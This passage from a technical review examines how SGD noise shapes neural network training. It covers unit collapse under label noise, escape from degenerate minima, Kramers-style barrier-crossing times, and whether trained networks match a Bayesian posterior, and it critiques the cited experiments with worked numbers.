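Chen and colleagues' theorem for a single neuron with label noise gives the same threshold when the activation function has slope one at zero. For η = 0.1 and σ²/B = 1, the threshold θ* is 0.05, so SGD switches off a unit with target strength c = 0.03, although gradient descent would learn it.

This is also the strength of weight decay that would make the origin the only minimum. For small c, the resemblance to weight decay extends beyond motion along the hyperbola. Once label noise has balanced the weights, the diffusion's long-run distribution for w = w1 = w2 above the threshold is

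p(w) ∝ |w|^(c/θ* − 2)·exp(−w²/(2θ*)).

The average product of the weights is then c − θ*, as it would be with weight decay of strength θ*. The average loss exceeds its minimum by cθ* − ½θ*², compared with ½c² if the unit is off. These amounts are equal at c = θ*, so at that learning rate noise switches a unit off just when the fluctuations in its weights raise the average loss as much as its contribution to the fit lowers it. If the learning rate later falls, the average loss would be lower with the unit on.

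To test the threshold, Chen and colleagues simulated the diffusion for a single neuron on 32 data points, with 1,000 noise realisations. The share of runs that collapsed changed abruptly near the predicted noise level. But the starting weights had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the experiment mainly tested whether runs escape from the neighbourhood of zero. It is weaker evidence on whether runs that start far away reach that neighbourhood.

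### Collapse in image classifiers

The larger experiments used two convolutional networks, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues replaced the ReLU activation with GELU, a smooth alternative, because the rescaling symmetry of ReLU may create further invariant sets. They counted a unit as vanishing if its incoming and outgoing weights were below 10 per cent of the largest norm in the layer, and two units as identical if the distance between their weights was about 10 per cent of their norms.

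After 100,000 training steps for VGG-16 and a million for ResNet-18, some layers contained large groups of nearly identical units. Units with similar incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights, as they must in the invariant set. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units. In VGG-16, the share of independent units fell sharply where the number of channels rises from 256 to 512, which suggests that the extra channels were largely redundant.

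In another experiment, the networks trained at a learning rate of 0.1 for various lengths of time before the rate dropped to 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by about 10,000 steps. But networks that stayed at the high rate longer reached higher test accuracy after the drop and had fewer independent units, on average over eight runs.

These results fit the theory, but they do not isolate the effect of gradient noise. All the networks used momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. At a learning rate of 0.1, this combination alone shrinks an unused weight to less than 1 per cent of its size in 10,000 steps. Weight decay also acts in proportion to the learning rate and the length of training, the two quantities the experiments varied. The theory predicts more collapse with smaller batches, which could have helped separate the explanations, but changing the batch size shifted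 the number of independent units in complicated ways.

Later work supports parts of this picture. In the small networks of *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026), strong SGD noise aligned the units until effectively only four distinct ones remained, with a low-noise example for contrast. A penalty on the units' activity also left four of 15 units active, so the cause of the collapse cannot be inferred from the final number of units. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) extends the theory of duplicate units with a continuous-time analysis and tests it on discrete SGD. The error from treating the steps as continuous vanishes on the invariant sets themselves.

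*Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) replaces each weight with a product of several factors and proves that SGD can never make a weight nonzero again once all its factors are zero. It describes the dynamics of collapse as poorly understood, including when a network collapses and to which simpler structure, and the effect on generalisation as unclear.

### The four landscapes of the "sticky" experiments

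Corlouer and a co-author compared SGD directly with the Bayesian posterior in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (2024). Their models have the form f(z) = Q(w)·z, where Q is a polynomial. The inputs and targets are independent standard Gaussian numbers, so the targets are pure label noise and the best output is zero. Up to constants, the average loss is Q(w)².

| Loss | Less degenerate place | More degenerate place | Bayesian posterior as n grows | SGD |
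|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w + w0)²·(w − w0)⁴ | w = −w0, λ = 1/2 | w = w0, λ = 1/4 | odds on w0 grow as n^(1/4) | nearly all runs moved to w0 |
| (w + w0)⁴·(w − w0)⁶ | w = −w0, λ = 1/4 | w = w0, λ = 1/6 | odds on w0 grow as n^(1/12) | no run left −w0 |
| w1²·(w1² + w2²)² | line w1 = 0, λ = 1/2 | origin, λ = 1/3 | share away from the origin falls as n^(−1/6) | runs crept along the line towards the origin |
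| w1⁴·(w1² + w2²)² | line w1 = 0, λ = 1/4, m = 1 | origin, λ = 1/4, m = 2 | share away from the origin falls as 1/log n | runs stayed where they met the line |

The values of λ and the growth rates follow from the standard volume law. Corlouer and a co-author use a formula that gives twice the standard value in one dimension, which does not affect the ranking there. In the last landscape, however, they assign the origin a different λ from the line, although the two differ only in multiplicity. The posterior therefore favors the origin only as weakly as it favors the crossing in model A. The second landscape is also a mild test, because a hundred times more data multiplies the posterior odds by only about 1.5.

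In the first landscape, with w0 = 1.8, 10,000 runs started at random points between −w0 and w0, using a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20. The share of runs near −w0 fell exponentially, and after 500 steps almost none remained there. The final distribution and the posterior favored the same minimum but had different shapes.

In the second landscape, runs that started in the basin of −w0 stayed there throughout the experiment, with or without momentum. More runs ended near w0 than near −w0, but only because w0's basin is wider and more runs started in it.

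The two-dimensional experiments used 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. In the third landscape, the runs started on the line w1 = 0 and zigzagged towards the origin, slowing as they approached, and had not reached it by the end. Their distribution did not match the posterior, but Corlouer and a co-author conjecture that both would eventually concentrate at the origin. In the fourth landscape, the runs descended to the line and then kept a constant distance from the origin. They remained spread along the line, while the posterior for 5,000 samples was already concentrating around the origin.

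### Why one valley lets SGD move and the other does not

The covariance formula for label noise implies that gradient noise on the minimum set acts only along ∇Q. In the third landscape, ∇Q at (0, w2) is (w2², 0), so the noise pushes the weights off the line w1 = 0. There, the loss decreases as w2 moves towards 0, so gradient steps shrink w2. This is the same drift towards lower curvature that label noise produces along smooth minimum sets. With σ = 1, w2 shrinks by about η²·w2³/B per step.

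That rate is so low that, for η = 0.01 and B = 20, SGD without momentum takes about 300,000 steps to move from w2 = 1 to w2 = ½. The curvature and the noise both decrease as w2 shrinks, so w2 falls only as one over the square root of the number of steps.

In the fourth landscape, ∇Q is zero everywhere on the line, so the noise does not push the weights in any direction. The same is true of Model B on the line w1 = 0.

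Corlouer and a co-author conclude more broadly that SGD cannot move along degenerate directions, because the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian near a critical point. The third landscape is a counterexample. The direction along its line is degenerate and has no noise, yet the runs move along it through excursions in the curved direction. The proportionality also holds only on the minimum set. Near the crossing in model A, for example, the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian are twice those of the single-example covariance divided by σ².

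### The escape tests

In further runs on the first landscape, Corlouer and the co-author varied the learning rate, the batch size and w0. SGD left the sharper minimum only when the learning rate was above about 0.007 and w0 was above about 1.6. Increasing w0 made escape easier, even though it raises the barrier between the minima, because it also sharpens the minimum at −w0. The batch size had little effect.

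They propose that a rare batch throws the weights far from the minimum, where the gradient is so large that the next step can carry them over the barrier. Such events occur at a constant rate, which accounts for the exponential decay. They attribute the weak effect of batch size to the noise falling only as 1/√B.

Unstable steps are probably at least as important. For the loss as defined in the paper, the curvature at −w0 is 16·w0⁴, or 168 when w0 = 1.8. The learning rate is 0.01, so the product of the two is 1.68. Gradient descent becomes unstable when this product reaches 2, even without noise. The curvature also varies between batches, and the product exceeds 2 for about a quarter of batches of 20. This would explain why the learning rate and sharpness matter so much more than the batch size. It also fits the second landscape, where the curvature at −w0 is zero, so small displacements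 cannot cause such overshooting. The experiments therefore do not show that noise moves SGD to whichever basin has the smaller λ.

### Three effects that look like trapping

In each of these cases, a run seems to be stuck, but the causes differ.

| Effect | Cause | Without the noise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow convergence | the gradient fades faster than the distance to the minimum | the run slows down in the same way | approach to the line w1 = 0 in model B |
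| Zero noise | every example has zero gradient at the point | the run can stay there too | hyperbola of model A without label noise |
| Active attraction | noise proportional to the distance outweighs the gradient | the run leaves | origin of model A with 0 < c < θ* |

The fourth landscape studied by Corlouer and a co-author combines all three. Near w2 = 1, the gradient alone brings w1 down to about 0.07 in 5,000 steps, after which w1 falls slowly. Label noise multiplies w1 by random factors, but this reduces it by only about 5 per cent over the same period. The noise is zero on the line, so nothing then moves the weights along it. Noiseless gradient descent would have stopped in nearly the same places, so the experiment is evidence that the weights stay put because the noise vanishes, not that noise attracts them to the line.

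Finding out why two units in a trained network have become nearly identical requires an intervention, such as restarting training from that point with the full gradient and no weight decay. If the units then separate, noise or weight decay was holding them together. If they stay together, the network may be at a true minimum, or the units may need much longer to separate.

*Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) studies how long SGD can take to separate nearly identical units. Exact duplicates never separate, but finite training usually produces units that differ slightly. SGD can separate these only by sampling inputs that distinguish them. If one input in a million distinguishes them and each batch contains 100 examples, such an input appears about once every 10,000 steps. A continuous-time model that averages over all inputs can then mispredict whether the units stay together.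 The paper connects this to loss of plasticity, in which a trained network becomes worse at learning new tasks.

### Simpler solutions or halted training

Zero noise leaves the weights wherever the gradient has brought them, whether or not that solution is simple. Active attraction does pull SGD towards networks with fewer distinct units, but the sets that attract it come from the architecture's symmetries. The pull depends on how strong the noise is relative to how much leaving the set would reduce the loss, not on whether the smaller network is correct.

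Chen and colleagues show how this can help in a two-layer linear network that learns from a noisy linear teacher. They assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, label noise aligned with the main directions of the data, and suitably aligned and balanced starting weights. Each independent component of the data then behaves like a separate copy of model A, with c equal to the component's strength. Gradient noise suppresses the components below θ*. If these consist mostly of label noise, ignoring them improves predictions on new data, and in simulations the student networks trained with more gradient noise generalised better. However, gradient noise suppresses weak components just as readily when they belong to the teacher.

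This also suggests why a long period at a high learning rate might help even after the loss has levelled off. Suppose θ* is 0.1 at η = 0.1 and falls to 0.01 at η = 0.01. A component of strength 0.05 typically shrinks by a factor of e¹⁰ during 1,000 steps at the high rate. After the rate drops, the origin repels the component again, but it needs about 12,500 steps to return to the size it had before those 1,000 steps. If training ends before then, the component is effectively absent from the network, whereas a component of strength 0.2 is learned throughout.

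The worst case is a network that loses its only unit. Ziyin and colleagues trained model B with the input fixed at 1 and targets of −1 or 2, so the best output is ½. At a learning rate of 0.001, the runs reached the minimum set, where the average squared error is 2.25. At 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at the origin, where the network outputs zero and the error is 2.5. The mean-logarithm criterion does not fully explain this result, because by that criterion the line w1 = 0 is attractive at this rate only where w2 is negative or above 1.25. More probably, a large step makes w2 negative, and the gradient then leads back to the origin but not past it.

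Another example from Ziyin and colleagues has four minima and random curvature that acts only on w1. SGD can converge only to the two minima with w1 = 0, because the noise persists at the others. These two are sharper than the others but also have lower loss. Ziyin and colleagues call their constructions toy examples and leave open whether large networks converge to saddles. They point out that trained networks often have negative Hessian eigenvalues, as one would expect if noise kept them at a saddle, but a network that stopped training before escaping a saddle would have them too.

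## Crossing barriers between separate minima

A loss landscape can also have several separate valleys with higher loss between them. The weights can move from one valley to another only if the noise pushes them uphill. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* still presents training as a series of such escapes, each taking a time that depends on the height of the barrier. The underlying formula comes from the physicist Hendrik Kramers's 1940 work on thermal escape.

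### Kramers' law

Take a single weight x in a valley with its lowest point at a. The loss rises by ΔL to a peak at b and falls again beyond it. If the noise has the same variance s²/B everywhere, the effective temperature is τ = ηs²/(2B), and the probability current is

J = −p·L′ − τ·p′ = −τ·exp(−L/τ)·(exp(L/τ)·p)′.

When crossings are rare, the runs still in the valley settle into a Gibbs distribution, and J is nearly constant along the way out. Integrating from a to a point beyond the peak, where p is zero because we count only runs that have not yet escaped, gives

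J·∫ exp(L/τ) dx = τ·exp(L(a)/τ)·p(a).

Nearly all of the integral comes from the neighbourhood of the peak, where it equals exp(L(b)/τ)·√(2πτ/|h_b|), with h_b the negative curvature at b. The probability of being in the valley is p(a)·√(2πτ/h_a). Dividing this probability by J gives the mean waiting time,

2π/√(h_a·|h_b|) · exp(ΔL/τ).

For example, the loss ¼·(x² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1 with curvature 2, and a barrier of height 0.25 at zero with curvature −1. With η = 0.1 and s² = 1, the formula gives:

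| Batch size | Temperature τ | ΔL/τ | Mean wait in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5 | 6,600 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 10 | 980,000 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 20 | 22 billion |

Halving the temperature squares the exponential factor. Halving the learning rate to do this also increases the number of steps by a further factor of two, because each step then covers half as much time.

With d weights, the factor in front becomes (2π/|h_b|)·√(|det H_b|/det H_a), where H_a and H_b are the Hessians at the minimum and at the saddle, and h_b is the saddle's one negative eigenvalue. At a degenerate minimum det H_a is zero, so the formula predicts an infinite wait. This is an artefact of treating the valley as a quadratic bowl. The derivation needs only the valley's total Gibbs weight, which the volume law supplies. For an ordinary saddle and a minimum set of finite extent, the wait is then proportional to

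τ^(λ − d/2)·(log 1/τ)^(m−1)·exp(ΔL/τ).

A run therefore stays longer in a valley whose λ is smaller by 1, by a factor of order 1/τ. At τ = 0.01 this factor is about 100, which is also the effect of raising the barrier by 4.6τ. The estimate assumes that a run explores the whole valley before leaving, which can take a very long time in flat directions.

### Noise that follows the curvature

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, replaced the constant noise with noise whose variance in each direction is the absolute curvature divided by B. The temperature along the escape path is then ηh_a/(2B) near the minimum and η|h_b|/(2B) near the saddle, where h_a and h_b are the curvatures along the path. The mean wait becomes

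(2π/|h_b|)·exp[(2B·ΔL/η)·(s/h_a + (1 − s)/|h_b|)],

where s, between 0 and 1, depends on how the climb divides between the two temperatures.

The curvature of the minimum, h_a, now appears in the exponent. With η = 0.1, B = 10, ΔL = 0.1, |h_b| = 2 and s = ½, escape takes about 57,000 steps from a minimum with h_a = 4 and about 100 million from one with h_a = 1. Under isotropic noise, the same difference in curvature would only double the escape time.

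Xie and colleagues tested the formula on a ten-dimensional test function and on small fully connected networks trained on four data sets, with 100 escapes for each setting. As predicted, the logarithm of the escape rate was linear in the batch size, 1/η and the inverse of the sharpness. But the sharpness test adds little to the learning-rate test, because they varied sharpness by replacing L(w) with L(√k·w). SGD on this new loss at learning rate η takes the same path, in rescaled weights, as SGD on the original loss at rate kη. The test therefore does not compare a sharp and a flat valley in the same landscape.

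The theory excludes degenerate minima in two ways. It expands the loss to second order and divides by h_a, so it predicts an infinite escape time for a valley with quartic walls along the escape path. It also ignores all directions of zero curvature, on the grounds that there is no noise along them. But with the numbers above and label noise of variance one, a run drifts a distance of order one along flat directions in about 1,000 steps. It could therefore reach a part of the valley with a different curvature long before it escapes.

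The assumption about noise at the saddle can fail too. In model A with c = 1, the two branches of the hyperbola are separate valleys, with a saddle between them at the origin, where the curvatures are 1 and −1. The gradient noise vanishes at the origin, and each step only multiplies w1 + w2 by a random factor. In the diffusion approximation, w1 + w2 never changes sign, so no run crosses from one branch to the other, even though the formula gives a finite wait. Discrete SGD can cross only in a step large enough to make the factor negative.

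### Noise that scales with the loss

For squared error, larger residuals increase both the loss and the gradient noise. In *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) approximate the batch noise covariance near a minimum as 2L(w)·H/B, where H is the Hessian at the minimum, so the noise grows as the loss rises away from the minimum. At a minimum with label noise of variance σ², L = σ²/2 and the covariance is the familiar σ²·H/B.

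Their derivation changes the clock. If a new time variable advances at a rate proportional to the current loss, the drift −L′ becomes −L′/L, which is minus the slope of log L, and the noise becomes constant with temperature ηh/B. Kramers' law then applies with log L in place of L. Let L_a be the loss at the minimum, L_b the loss at the saddle and h the curvature at the minimum along the escape path. Converted back to ordinary time, the wait is proportional to

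(L_b/L_a)^(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2),

where n is the number of directions in which the minimum has substantial curvature.

The wait therefore depends on the ratio of the losses, not their difference. With B/(ηh) = 10 and n = 1, climbing from a loss of 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the wait by about 1,400, while an equal climb from 0.01 to 0.11 multiplies it by 86 billion. If L_a is zero, the wait is infinite because there is no noise at the minimum. Kramers' law with constant noise would give both climbs the same factor and predict a finite wait even when L_a is zero.

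Each additional steep direction shortens the wait by a factor of √(L_b/L_a), because the stronger noise near the saddle spreads runs more widely there. On a smooth minimum set with quadratic walls, the local learning coefficient λ equals n/2, so a smaller λ prolongs the stay, but only by a factor of L_b/L_a per unit. The formula does not establish this for singular points, because Mori and colleagues assume that the steep directions are the same throughout the basin and that the weights move only along them. The first assumption fails even on the hyperbola of model A, where the steep direction changes from place to place.

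The experiments measured how long the loss took to exceed a chosen threshold, because it is hard to tell when a network crosses a barrier. One experiment used linear regression, which has no barriers, and the other used a network with ten hidden units that classified handwritten digits as even or odd. In both, the time grew as a power of the ratio of the threshold loss to the minimum loss. For the network, the researchers estimated n at roughly 10 and found that n = 9 fitted best. These results support the account of fluctuations within a valley, but they do not test what happens at a saddle.

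### An energy for each connected set of critical points

Escape times can be used to compare valleys one barrier at a time. In *What is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) considered all the barriers in a landscape together and analyzed the discrete steps of SGD directly. They used large-deviations theory, which estimates the probabilities of very unlikely paths.

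For Gaussian noise of variance s²/B in every direction, a path w(t) has the cost

(B/(2s²))·∫ |dw/dt + ∇L|² dt,

and the probability that SGD stays close to it is roughly exp(−cost/η). Following the gradient downhill costs nothing. Climbing the same route in reverse costs 2B·ΔL/s², which gives the exponent ΔL/τ of Kramers' law.

The theory groups the critical points into connected components, so a whole curve of minima counts as one. Each path between components has an action, which measures how unlikely SGD is to follow it, and each ordered pair of components is assigned the lowest action of any path from the first to the second. The energy E of a component is defined by drawing one arrow from every other component so that all routes lead to the chosen one. E is the lowest total action of any such arrangement. In the long run, SGD visits the neighbourhood of each component with a frequency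 roughly proportional to exp(−E/η), where the step size η acts as a temperature.

With isotropic Gaussian noise of constant strength, E equals 2B·L/s² plus a constant, so the global minimum has the lowest energy. With uneven noise, a shallower minimum can have the lowest energy instead. Suppose two minima have losses of 0 and 0.1, and the barrier between them is at 0.3. Let the noise variance be 1 on the side of the deeper minimum and 0.25 on the other side. Leaving the deeper minimum then requires an energy of 2·0.3/1 = 0.6, while leaving the shallower one requires 2·0.2/0.25 = 1.6. SGD is therefore more likely to be near the shallower minimum by a factor of about exp(1/η), which is 22,000 at η = 0.1. When the noise depends on both curvature and loss, as Mori and colleagues propose, the bound from Azizian and colleagues depends on the inverse of the curvature but only on the logarithm of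 the depth.

This theory allows degenerate minima but cannot rank them by degeneracy, because it determines only the limit of η times the logarithm of each probability as η goes to zero. A factor such as η^λ contributes η·λ·log η, which vanishes in that limit. In model A with c = 0, both axes and their crossing belong to one component and have the same energy. The same is true of the two lines in model B.

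The theory also requires some noise in every direction at every point. Mini-batch noise from N training examples spans at most N − 1 directions, so without added noise a network with more weights than examples violates this condition everywhere.

### The time to reach a global minimum

How long SGD takes to approach a distribution over components is a separate question. In *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) prove that the mean number of steps to reach a global minimum is approximately exp(E/η). The exponents of their upper and lower bounds match as closely as desired when the step size η is small enough. Here E is a different energy, which depends on the starting point and on the traps a run may encounter. It is zero from every starting point exactly when all local minima are global, in which case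 the time grows more slowly than exponentially in 1/η.

Traps off the direct route can also raise the mean time to reach the global minimum. Suppose three minima lie in a row and runs start at the middle one. Leaving towards the global minimum requires a climb of 5τ, while leaving the other way requires a climb of 8τ and leads into a trap that takes a climb of 12τ to leave. Only about 5 per cent of runs fall into the trap, but each stays there for a time of order e¹², or 163,000, compared with e⁵, or about 150, for the direct route. The trapped runs raise the mean to about e⁹, or 8,100, which is far longer than a typical run takes.

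In a two-dimensional example with three minima, the researchers made 500 runs at each step size η. The mean time grew exponentially with 1/η, at close to the predicted rate. The individual times formed two clusters, roughly corresponding to runs that went directly and runs that first fell into the trap.

The lower bound also requires the gradient to push the weights back towards the set of global minima with a strength at least proportional to their distance from that set. Both example models with zero target violate this condition near the crossing.

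### Runs that stay in their first basin

Exponential waiting times suggest that many runs end before any crossing. In *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations*, Li, Wang and Wang (2024) prove such waiting times for a diffusion model of networks with normalisation layers, whose loss does not change when all weights are multiplied by the same positive factor. With learning rate η and weight decay μ, nearly every run descends into a basin and reaches an equilibrium along its bottom after on the order of 1/(ημ) steps, up to a logarithmic factor. The run then stays in that basin for at least exp(C/√(ημ)) steps, where C is a positive constant that depends on the landscape, so runs could approach a global equilibrium only over exponentially long times.

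For η = 0.1 and μ = 0.0005, 1/(ημ) is 20,000 steps, well within a normal training run. A measured distribution can therefore stop changing even if it is unrelated to the relative probabilities of different basins.

The researchers trained a convolutional network with 1,786 weights on 1,280 MNIST images, with 15 runs from each of two starting points. After 800,000 steps, the distances between runs from the same starting point had levelled off, but runs from different starting points remained much further apart. A slightly larger network on CIFAR-10 behaved the same way. This fits the theorem, but large distances do not prove that a barrier separates the groups. Networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units can also lie far apart, and slow motion along a single connected valley could keep the groups separate for a long time.

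The theorem assumes that the critical points form smooth surfaces with quadratic walls, which excludes singular points. It also assumes noise in every direction along the minimum set, except the one that rescales all the weights together. This second assumption excludes noise proportional to the Hessian and networks that fit every example exactly. Label noise of constant variance therefore does not produce the theorem's local equilibrium.

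### Escape early in training

SGD may cross between basins earlier in training even if it stays in one basin late in training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Transient learning dynamics drive escape from sharp valleys in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, attribute the selection of flat valleys to this earlier phase. A later version, *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), includes a model with one flat and one sharp valley. In this model, SGD noise deepens the flat valley and raises the floor of the sharp one, making the flat valley more probable than it would be at equilibrium without these changes. Kramers' law gives the crossing rate in each direction.

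A growing barrier can trap runs in the valleys they occupy. Suppose a run in the sharp valley initially has a 1 per cent chance of leaving at each step, and ΔL/τ rises by 1 every 100 steps. Ignoring returns, 63 per cent of runs eventually leave, nearly all of them in the first 500 steps. If stronger noise makes ΔL/τ rise half as fast, with the same initial chance of leaving, 86 per cent leave. The final share of runs in each valley depends on how long runs could easily cross between the valleys, and need not match the share in any equilibrium.

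Large steps can also carry the weights out of a minimum without a slow climb. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) studies the catapult mechanism, in which an update overshoots, the loss rises sharply, and the weights later settle in a flatter region. Full-batch gradient descent can also do this, but with SGD the spikes often recur during training. If ηh is 2.5, for example, each step reverses the displacement and enlarges it by half, so it grows about a thousandfold in 17 steps. The height of the barrier has little influence on when such an escape begins.

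### Which barriers a finite run can cross

For the double-well loss with η = 0.1, a run of one million steps crosses the barrier once on average if the barrier is about 10τ high. For a run 100 times longer, that height rises only to about 14.6τ. A barrier of one or two τ barely separates the valleys. Slow barrier crossing can therefore explain the choice of valley only if the barrier height falls within a fairly narrow range. Reaching the long-run proportions requires several crossings in each direction.

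Learning-rate schedules narrow the range further. A barrier of 5τ becomes one of 50τ when the learning rate falls tenfold, so any crossings must happen before the drop. The account also holds only if the noise persists all the way to the saddle and the valley's shape changes little before the run crosses. Model A with c = 1 fails the first condition, and drift along a degenerate valley can violate the second.

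In the models with crossings, barriers have even less effect on whether a run ends at a more or less degenerate minimum. In model A with c = 0 and in model B, the minimum set is connected, so a run can reach the more degenerate points without any increase in loss.

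## Whether trained networks are distributed like a Bayesian posterior

Training the same network many times from different random weights gives a distribution of solutions, which researchers can compare with the Bayesian posterior. The comparison matters partly because a random sample from the posterior often predicts better than the weights with the lowest loss. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) attributes this to the sample's probability of landing in a given minimum, which is proportional to the total posterior weight around that minimum.

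Mandt and colleagues derived an approximate match between SGD's distribution and the Bayesian posterior for quadratic minima. The "sticky" experiments on small singular landscapes gave mixed results. For larger networks, the answer depends on whether one compares the weights or only the functions they compute.

### Comparing functions instead of weights

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared functions, defining each by the labels that a network gives to a fixed test set, usually 100 images from two classes. Two networks that agree on all 100 images count as the same function, even if their weights differ. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions that fit the training set perfectly.

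The Bayesian probability of a function is the chance that random weights produce it, given that they classify every training example correctly. Its probability under SGD is the share of training runs that produce it. To estimate this share, Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors.

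The main experiment trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 examples to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. With squared-error loss and a million samples from each distribution, the average test error was 1.61 per cent for the Bayesian functions and 1.88 per cent for those found by SGD. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian probability and 97.70 per cent of SGD's. For the most common functions, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. By comparison, an average function that fits the training set has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

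Similar correlations appeared for convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network trained on film reviews and a small network trained on ionosphere data. They also appeared with Adam and other variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the bias towards functions that generalise comes from the network's architecture, which determines how much volume each function occupies in weight space.

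Mingard and colleagues approximated the Bayesian posterior by replacing the network with a Gaussian process, because random weights almost never fit 10,000 images. The outputs of a random network approach this distribution as its layers become infinitely wide, and for squared error one can sample its posterior directly. Cross-entropy loss required a further approximation, and the probabilities then matched less closely. The researchers suspect that this approximation caused the weaker match, but a real difference between SGD and the posterior could also explain it. They also cite a study that sampled finite networks and found larger differences in performance.

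The agreement is less detailed than one might expect from 913 shared functions. Errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's probability can be estimated well from the error rates on the 100 individual images. If SGD and the Gaussian process misclassify the same few images at similar rates, their function probabilities will agree automatically. A larger test set would make the comparison stricter, but doubling its size roughly squares the number of training runs needed.

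The match became much weaker when 20 per cent of the training labels were random. On a test set of 50 images, the average error was 5.8 per cent for the Gaussian process and 13.4 per cent for the trained networks. The functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3 per cent of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3 per cent of the trained networks' probability.

Mingard and colleagues suggest that functions occupying a larger volume of weight space also have larger basins of attraction, meaning that more starting points lead to them. If the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the difference in volume outweighs all other influences on training. With random labels, the volumes differ less, so other influences matter more.

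This explanation requires neither gradient noise nor an equilibrium. The functions found by an idealised gradient descent, with an infinitely wide network and infinitely small steps, accounted for 65.8 per cent of SGD's probability. With Adam and cross-entropy, however, the average error rose from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent as the batch size grew from 32 to 512, and quadrupling the learning rate lowered it to 2.14 per cent. With squared error, larger batches improved generalisation.

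Comparing functions also can't show where in a set of minima the weights end up. In model A with c = 1, every point on the hyperbola computes the same function, so SGD with label noise would match the posterior perfectly by this measure, even though its weights gather near the flattest points.

### Diffusion through a porous landscape

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) study the weights themselves, starting from how far they travel during training. Under Brownian motion, the distance R from the starting point grows as the square root of time. In many networks it grows more slowly than this late in training, which physicists call sub-diffusion.

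The theory models SGD as spreading through the low-loss weights like water through the pores in soil. It uses two exponents. The walk dimension d_walk relates the distance travelled to time, R ~ t^(1/d_walk), and equals 2 for Brownian motion. The spectral dimension d_s relates the volume of weights visited to time, V ~ t^(d_s/2).

A relation from the physics of porous materials, due to Alexander and Orbach, links these exponents to the fractal dimension of the material. Hennick and De Baerdemacker use the local learning coefficient λ as that fractal dimension. This gives d_walk = 2λ/d_s, or

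log R = (d_s/(2λ))·log t + constant.

They also prove that d_s is at most λ at long times and small learning rates.

Substituting λ for the fractal dimension fails for a simple valley. For the loss ½·w1² with isotropic noise, λ = 1/2. The weights spread along the line w1 = 0 by ordinary Brownian motion, so d_s = 1 and d_walk = 2. The formula instead predicts d_walk = 1, which would make distance grow in proportion to time, and d_s exceeds λ. Using the line's ordinary dimension of 1 would give the correct d_walk. A fractal dimension describes how much of the material lies within a given distance, whereas λ describes how the volume changes with the tolerance in the loss.

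For the long-run distribution, the theory replaces the noise covariance with a single number D. The proof that this is possible lets the learning rate become small or the batch large. But that makes all the noise vanish without making it more even. If the noise variance is proportional to curvature, directions with curvatures of 10 and 0.001 have variances that differ by a factor of 10,000 at every learning rate. With D constant in a region, the result is again a Gibbs measure,

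p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/D), with D = ξ^(2 − d_walk),

where ξ is the length over which one averages the motion. Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe this as a tempered posterior, meaning a posterior at a different temperature. Since D depends on λ and d_s, the temperature is supposed to account for how accessible each region is to SGD.

### What the measured slopes test

The main experiments estimate λ by sampling (λ̂ in the table), fit a straight line to log R against log t, and calculate d_s from the slope.

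| Network | Slope d_s/(2λ̂) | d_s | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 0.33 | 21.4 | 32 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 0.32 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.49 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| ResNet18 | 0.004 | 0.57 | 72.05 |
| ResNet34 | 0.004 | 0.62 | 73.5 |
| VGG16 | 0.0004 | 0.14 | 159.7 |

The top three are small language models, which the researchers trained for another 1,000 steps on their original data. The others are image classifiers. The straight line accounts for about 98 per cent of the variation in log R for the language models and nearly all of it for the classifiers. (The paper prints a slope of 0.001 for VGG16, but its λ̂ and d_s give 0.0004.)

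In all six networks d_s is smaller than λ̂, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker present as confirmation. But they calculate d_s as 2λ̂ times the slope, so d_s is at most λ̂ exactly when the slope is at most ½. Any network whose weights move more slowly than Brownian motion therefore passes this test, whatever its λ. A real test would measure the visited volume separately and use it to predict the slope.

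Further runs suggest that λ̂ is a poor predictor of the speed of the motion. In 50 runs with the same architecture on MNIST, λ̂ stayed between 18 and 24, while d_s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5. Hennick and De Baerdemacker attribute the negative values of d_s to negative estimates of λ early in training. In MNIST networks trained with large batches and low learning rates, total displacement correlates strongly with average λ̂, a result that doesn't depend on d_s. Training progress could affect both quantities, so the correlation doesn't establish that λ controls the motion.

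### Other reasons for slow displacement

An ordinary quadratic minimum can also produce slopes below ½, without a porous landscape. Suppose a run starts at such a minimum with label noise, so that the variance eventually reaches the same level in every curved direction. A direction with curvature h reaches that level in a time of about 1/h, so after time t only directions with curvature above roughly 1/t have contributed fully. If the number of directions with curvature above h is proportional to h^(−s), with s between 0 and 1, the squared displacement grows as t^s and the slope is s/2. A slope of 0.33 would require an s of about 2/3.

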